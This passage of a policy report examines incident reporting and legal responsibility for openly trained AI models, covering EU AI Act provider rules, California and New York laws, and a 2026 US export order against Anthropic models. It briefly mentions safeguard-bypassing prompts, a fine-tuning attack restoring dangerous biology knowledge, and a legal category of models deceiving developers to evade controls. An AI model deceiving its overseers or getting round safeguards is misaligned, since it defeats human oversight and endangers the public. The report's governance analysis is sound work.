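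### What AI incident databases collect

Existing AI incident databases are mainly useful for studying harm that is already public. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, groups news reports and other accounts of the same event so that researchers can compare cases. The OECD's monitor uses software to find incidents in the news. Both help a project learn what has happened elsewhere, but they are likely to omit near misses that no journalist heard about.

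In 2024, MITRE, a nonprofit that advises the US government, started a scheme that is closer to the aviation system. Organisations can submit AI security incidents in confidence, and MITRE shares anonymised versions among participants. This is useful for attacks on AI systems, and confidentiality helps protect an organisation's reputation. But an engineer who fears blame would get little protection from a scheme that accepts reports only through employers.

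Flaws can be reported before they harm anyone. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel et al., 2025) proposes three changes for general-purpose AI. Researchers would use a standard form that identifies the system and explains how to reproduce the flaw. Developers would accept a broad range of reports and promise not to punish good-faith research. A coordination centre would tell every developer who might be affected by a flaw, since a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

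The third proposal would help open projects most, because their published models have derivatives that the original team doesn't control and may not know about. But a centre that contacts dozens of developers would make leaks more likely, so it would need rules about membership and deadlines, much like those of the Linux distributors.

### An incident procedure for an open project

A project should publish its procedure before a run begins. The safety officer, the panel and the log of withheld information considered earlier would handle the first response, and the rest of the procedure could be fairly short:

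- **Scope.** The project should accept reports of dangerous capabilities, security flaws, illegal or poisoned data, and near misses such as a safeguard that someone accidentally switched off.
- **A private address.** Two people should be able to read incoming reports, and one should reply within a day. PHP's security team doesn't judge a report until a person has read it and tried to reproduce the problem, according to Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*. That is a good rule for AI-written reports too.
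- **A deadline.** The clock should start with the first report. Fourteen days is a reasonable limit for a flaw in the project's own software, while a dangerous capability may need the thirty-day schedule.
- **An early end to secrecy.** If a second person reports the same problem independently, or someone outside the group hints at it, the team should decide that day whether to publish its prepared warning.
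- **Withdrawals.** When the team removes a file, it should leave a notice explaining what holders of old copies should do. It should contact the developers of models built on the file, and avoid publishing a list that leads people to the dangerous part.
- **Protection for people.** Contributors should be able to report their own mistakes to someone outside the project. The project should promise not to punish honest errors that they report promptly, but exclude deliberate harm.
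- **A public account.** Once the danger has passed, the team should publish a timeline, the cause and the changes it has made, and send the account to an incident database. Any legal duty to report sooner takes priority.

A small team may struggle to do all this. PHP's security team worked through more than 100 invalid, duplicate or unreproducible reports between July and mid-October, while publishing only 15 CVEs. AI will probably produce as many reports about open models, and some will be wrong in ways that take a specialist hours to confirm. Several projects could share an outside group that receives reports and tests the serious ones, while each project still decides whether to stop its own run.

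## Whom does the law hold responsible?

AI laws in Europe and the United States mostly put the legal duty to report an incident on the model's developer. The developer is easy to identify at OpenAI but harder to identify at Marin, where a nonprofit employs the engineers, a foundation gave the computing, a cloud company runs the chips, and outsiders contribute code.

### The provider in EU law

The EU's AI Act places most duties for a general-purpose AI model on its *provider*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defines the provider as the organisation that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. The provider can be based anywhere. The Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ operations to train.

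Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, including as a download. A private company reaches that point at launch, but an open project may reach it with its first public checkpoint, even if the team considers the file unfinished. The Act covers only supply "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anybody pays, so a nonprofit could argue that its research checkpoints fall outside it. That argument would be risky, because the Act has an exemption for free models, which suggests that giving a model away does not by itself put it outside the Act.

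The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) also deal with joint projects. If a consortium builds a model, the provider is usually its coordinator or the consortium itself, depending on the facts and the contracts, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) explains. A site that merely hosts the file does not become the provider. On that reading, these are the likely providers of three models built in public:

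| Model | Training computation | Compared with 10²³ | Likely provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin's 535-billion-parameter model | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 26 times as much | Open Athena |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | Nearly 5 times as much | Covenant AI |
| Pluralis-8B | 2.6 × 10²² | About a quarter | Pluralis Research, if the model counts as general-purpose at all |

Open Athena is the best candidate for Marin's provider because it employs the engineers and announced the run. But the model is named after the project, which began at Stanford, so a regulator would want to know who signed for the chips and who publishes the weights. A written agreement naming the provider would settle much of this before a run. For BLOOM, a regulator would probably have turned to Hugging Face, which led the collaboration. A run without an operator would have no obvious coordinator. The guidelines are not binding, and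 only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the law.

Someone who continues another project's run can become a provider too. The Commission's test is whether the additional training uses more than a third of the original model's computation. If a team halts a run after completing a fraction *f* of it and a successor does the rest, the successor's share relative to the halted checkpoint is:

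(1 − f) ÷ f

This is more than a third whenever *f* is below 75%, so anyone who finished Marin's run from 60% would be a provider, but their duties would cover only the training they added.

*Deep Ignorance* tested a fine-tuning attack meant to restore a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. The attack would take about one 60,000th of the computation of Marin's large run, so the person who did it would not become a provider, even if the altered model was much more dangerous than the original.

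### What the open-source exemption covers

Providers normally have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to companies that build on the model and, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. The Act exempts free and open-source models from all three duties. To qualify, a project must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Marin already publishes its data sources, so the summary should be easy to write.

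A project can lose the exemption by making money from the model, for example by charging for hosted access, or through the terms of its licence. The guidelines allow proportionate safeguards against high-risk uses, so BLOOM's ban on specific harmful uses might be acceptable. A licence that banned further training of a halted checkpoint would be harder to defend, because it would take away the right to change the model.

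The exemption disappears entirely if a model poses *systemic risk*, which broadly means that its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Commission presumes this above 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then:

- test the model, including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce risks to the EU as a whole;
- track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay;
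- protect the model and the machines it runs on against theft and misuse.

The Act doesn't ban open release of such a model. But a project that publishes checkpoints as it trains would struggle to show that it had assessed and reduced the risks first, and it can protect only unpublished checkpoints.

A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, using evidence such as benchmark results or scaling laws, but it must meet the extra duties while the Commission considers the case. Marin's public forecasts would help with that argument.

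The duties don't require a provider to halt training at any particular test result. But since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to order a provider to reduce a risk or recall a model, and the Commission can impose fines. An open project ordered to recall a model could do no more than withdraw it.

### How Marin compares with the legal thresholds

California and New York set their threshold ten times higher than the EU's line for systemic risk. The costs in this table are for chips alone, at Marin's training speed and the $4 to $10 per chip-hour used earlier:

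| Law | Threshold in operations | Marin's 2.6 × 10²⁴ compared | Cost of reaching the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | 10²³ | 26 times the threshold | $0.2–0.5 million |
| EU AI Act, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | About a quarter | $21–52 million |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | About a fortieth | $210–520 million |

Under these laws, Marin must therefore provide a copyright policy and a data summary in the EU, but has no obligations in California or New York. This would hold even if the true computation were 30% above the estimate, the largest error the EU guidelines allow, because Marin would still be at only about a third of the systemic-risk threshold.

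Successive projects could reach the threshold together, however, because the EU also counts the computation used to train any earlier model that a developer starts from. If someone added another 7.4 × 10²⁴ operations to Marin's finished model, the total would reach 10²⁵, although neither project had used that much alone. Failed experiments and evaluations don't count, but computation used to generate private training data does, even if the developer throws the data away.

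California's law applies to a *frontier developer*, defined in the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) as a person who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or has started training one and intends to use that many. An open project's published plan would show its intention from the first day. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, so an open project could report a hazard without publishing it.

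Most of the incidents that developers must report involve actual harm, such as a death after someone steals a model's weights. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, materially increasing the risk of a catastrophe. If a volunteer found that a public checkpoint could help someone make a biological weapon, even a developer above the threshold would not have to report the finding until harm occurred.

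The heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and only they face fines. An affiliate's revenue counts towards that total, but an affiliate has to control the developer or be under common control with it. Donating computing would not by itself make a foundation an affiliate. The law's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for managing the risk of such incidents, so they would not cover Marin's volunteers.

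New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same computation and revenue thresholds but shortens the normal reporting deadline to 72 hours, according to the law firm Davis Polk. PolicyRisk's summary mentions an exemption for accredited New York colleges and universities doing academic research. On that reading, the exemption would not cover a model from Stanford or from a nonprofit like Open Athena.

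The June 2026 federal executive order created only a voluntary scheme. Davis Polk found no federal incident-reporting standard that could replace New York's, and noted that the Trump administration had threatened to sue over the state AI laws it considers most onerous.

### When capable models need less computation

Legal thresholds based on computation get weaker as training methods improve. With another tenfold gain like Snowball's, a run the size of Marin's largest could produce a model that would take 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations with today's methods. The EU would not presume systemic risk, because the legal count would still be 2.6 × 10²⁴.

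If methods improve by a constant factor each year, the time it takes to close a gap is:

years = log(gap) ÷ log(yearly improvement)

If methods become three times as efficient every year, a run with Marin's current amount of computation could match one of today's 10²⁵ models in about 15 months and a 10²⁶ model in a little over three years. With a tenfold yearly improvement, it would take seven months and 19 months respectively. These times don't indicate when a model becomes dangerous, but they are short compared with the time it usually takes to pass a law.

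EU law addresses this problem by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and it must adjust the threshold when technology changes. An open project would give the panel unusually good evidence because the scientists could test the checkpoints themselves.

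California has no such designation power. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the law's definitions each year, but the legislature would have to adopt them. Lawmakers acknowledged the gap in SB 53, which includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation.

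Lawmakers had a reason to base the threshold on computation. The department must aim for definitions that developers can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. A developer knows its computing budget in advance but learns what the model can do only by testing it. Open development partly solves this problem, because outsiders can verify test results on a public checkpoint. A project could promise to follow the incident rules once its model reaches a certain score, however much computation it used. California's law encourages voluntary reports about models below its threshold.

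### A steward for open-source software

EU law already places lighter responsibilities on an organisation that looks after a project without owning it. The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of digital products, calls such an organisation an *open-source software steward*. A steward gives sustained support to the development of particular free software intended for commercial use and helps keep it viable, but is not its manufacturer. The Apache Software Foundation is the kind of organisation this describes.

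A steward must have a documented cybersecurity policy, encourage people to report flaws and cooperate with the authorities. The Act's reporting rules, which took effect on 11 September 2026, require an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. These rules apply to stewards only to the extent that they are involved in developing the software, or when a serious incident affects systems they provide for its development. The Act exempts stewards from its fines.

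These rules probably apply to Marin's training software if businesses use it. They are less certain to apply to a file of model weights, because the Act defines software as computer code and the weights are numbers that do nothing until code runs them. The Act would more clearly cover an application built around the model. But even if the weights qualified, the reporting duty concerns security flaws in the product, and a model that gives good advice on making a virus may have none.

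The steward role would still be a useful model for an AI law. Lawmakers could require every large open project to name a steward with a public address, a written incident procedure and a duty to report dangerous capabilities as well as attacks. Exempting honest stewards from fines would make it easier for a small nonprofit to accept the job. It would also leave little to deter negligence, so the exemption should not cover a steward that deliberately hides a report.

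Unlike a software steward, an AI steward would also need control over new uploads. Otherwise a project could appoint an organisation that receives every warning but can't act on any of them. Open Athena could be the steward for Marin. For a run like Pluralis-8B, the natural steward is the company that decides which machines can join.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government showed in June 2026 how quickly it could remove a model from use without any AI-specific statute. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, it directed Anthropic to suspend access to two models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Gizmodo reported that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality,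 so it switched off both models for everyone.

The directive was an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that such a letter imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. The department had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds:

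- a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security;
- a regulation on exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic said the demonstration had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the process set out in statute.

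Two weeks later the Commerce Department allowed some trusted US organisations to use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*.

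The order's legal basis was shaky. Customers sent questions to Anthropic's servers and received answers, but never the models themselves. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an exchange of questions and answers as a release of the model's technology. A customer sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

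### Could a similar order reach an open project?

An open project is more exposed to export controls than Anthropic was. When Marin uploads a checkpoint, people abroad receive the weights themselves, which Rozenshtein considers the "cleanest fit" for export controls. The Commerce Department would not need to argue that answering a question is an export.

Publication would also be a defence against such an order. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the export rules exempt widely disseminated software, which reflects the constitutional protection of access to information. Tech Policy Press adds that open-weight models have so far escaped export restrictions because nobody can contain them once they are public. An order would therefore be most likely to succeed before an upload, when the department could argue that the exemption doesn't yet apply. A court might still see a ban on publishing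 as a restriction on speech.

The likely effect on each party is different:

| Party | What an order might require | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The project, such as Open Athena | Keep new checkpoints from all foreign nationals | Checkpoints already published may be exempt |
| The site that hosts the weights | Block downloads by foreign nationals | The same exemption, and other sites have copies |
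| The cloud company | Stop foreign nationals reaching unpublished weights on its machines | Renting chips to an American project does not by itself export the model |
| The funder | Very little | A gift of money or computing within the United States does not export the model |

The wording used against Anthropic would badly disrupt an open project such as Marin. A public download page can't reliably check a visitor's nationality, so the project would have to stop publishing weights. Marin also accepts contributors from anywhere, including the researcher from Jülich who worked on Snowball. It might have to keep its own foreign staff away from unpublished checkpoints, which could halt the run if they operate it.

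The export-control order would restrict who receives the model, but American engineers could go on training it on American machines. To stop the training, the government would need another legal power or the cooperation of somebody who controls the chips. A cloud company might cooperate without an order, and so might a funder whose other business depends on export licences.

Sanctions law would probably be a weaker tool against published weights because it bars controls on "informational materials", and the customer suing over the Anthropic order has argued that Fable and its outputs belong in that category. The Commerce Department could instead write a general control for models above some technical threshold. Mayer Brown suggests that developers would then at least know what concerns the government. Many companies would oppose a control that covered open weights. *Open letters about AI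 development* (Willison, 2026) describes a July letter defending open-weight models, organised by Microsoft and signed by 235 companies. Willison reads it as an attempt to prevent such restrictions.

None of these orders would recover the copies. The government could frighten American sites into deleting theirs, but it couldn't make somebody in another country delete a file, and the attention might lead more people to look for one. If a project waits three weeks before publishing each checkpoint, the government can still stop the release during that time. Some contributors will see that as a reason to oppose the delay.
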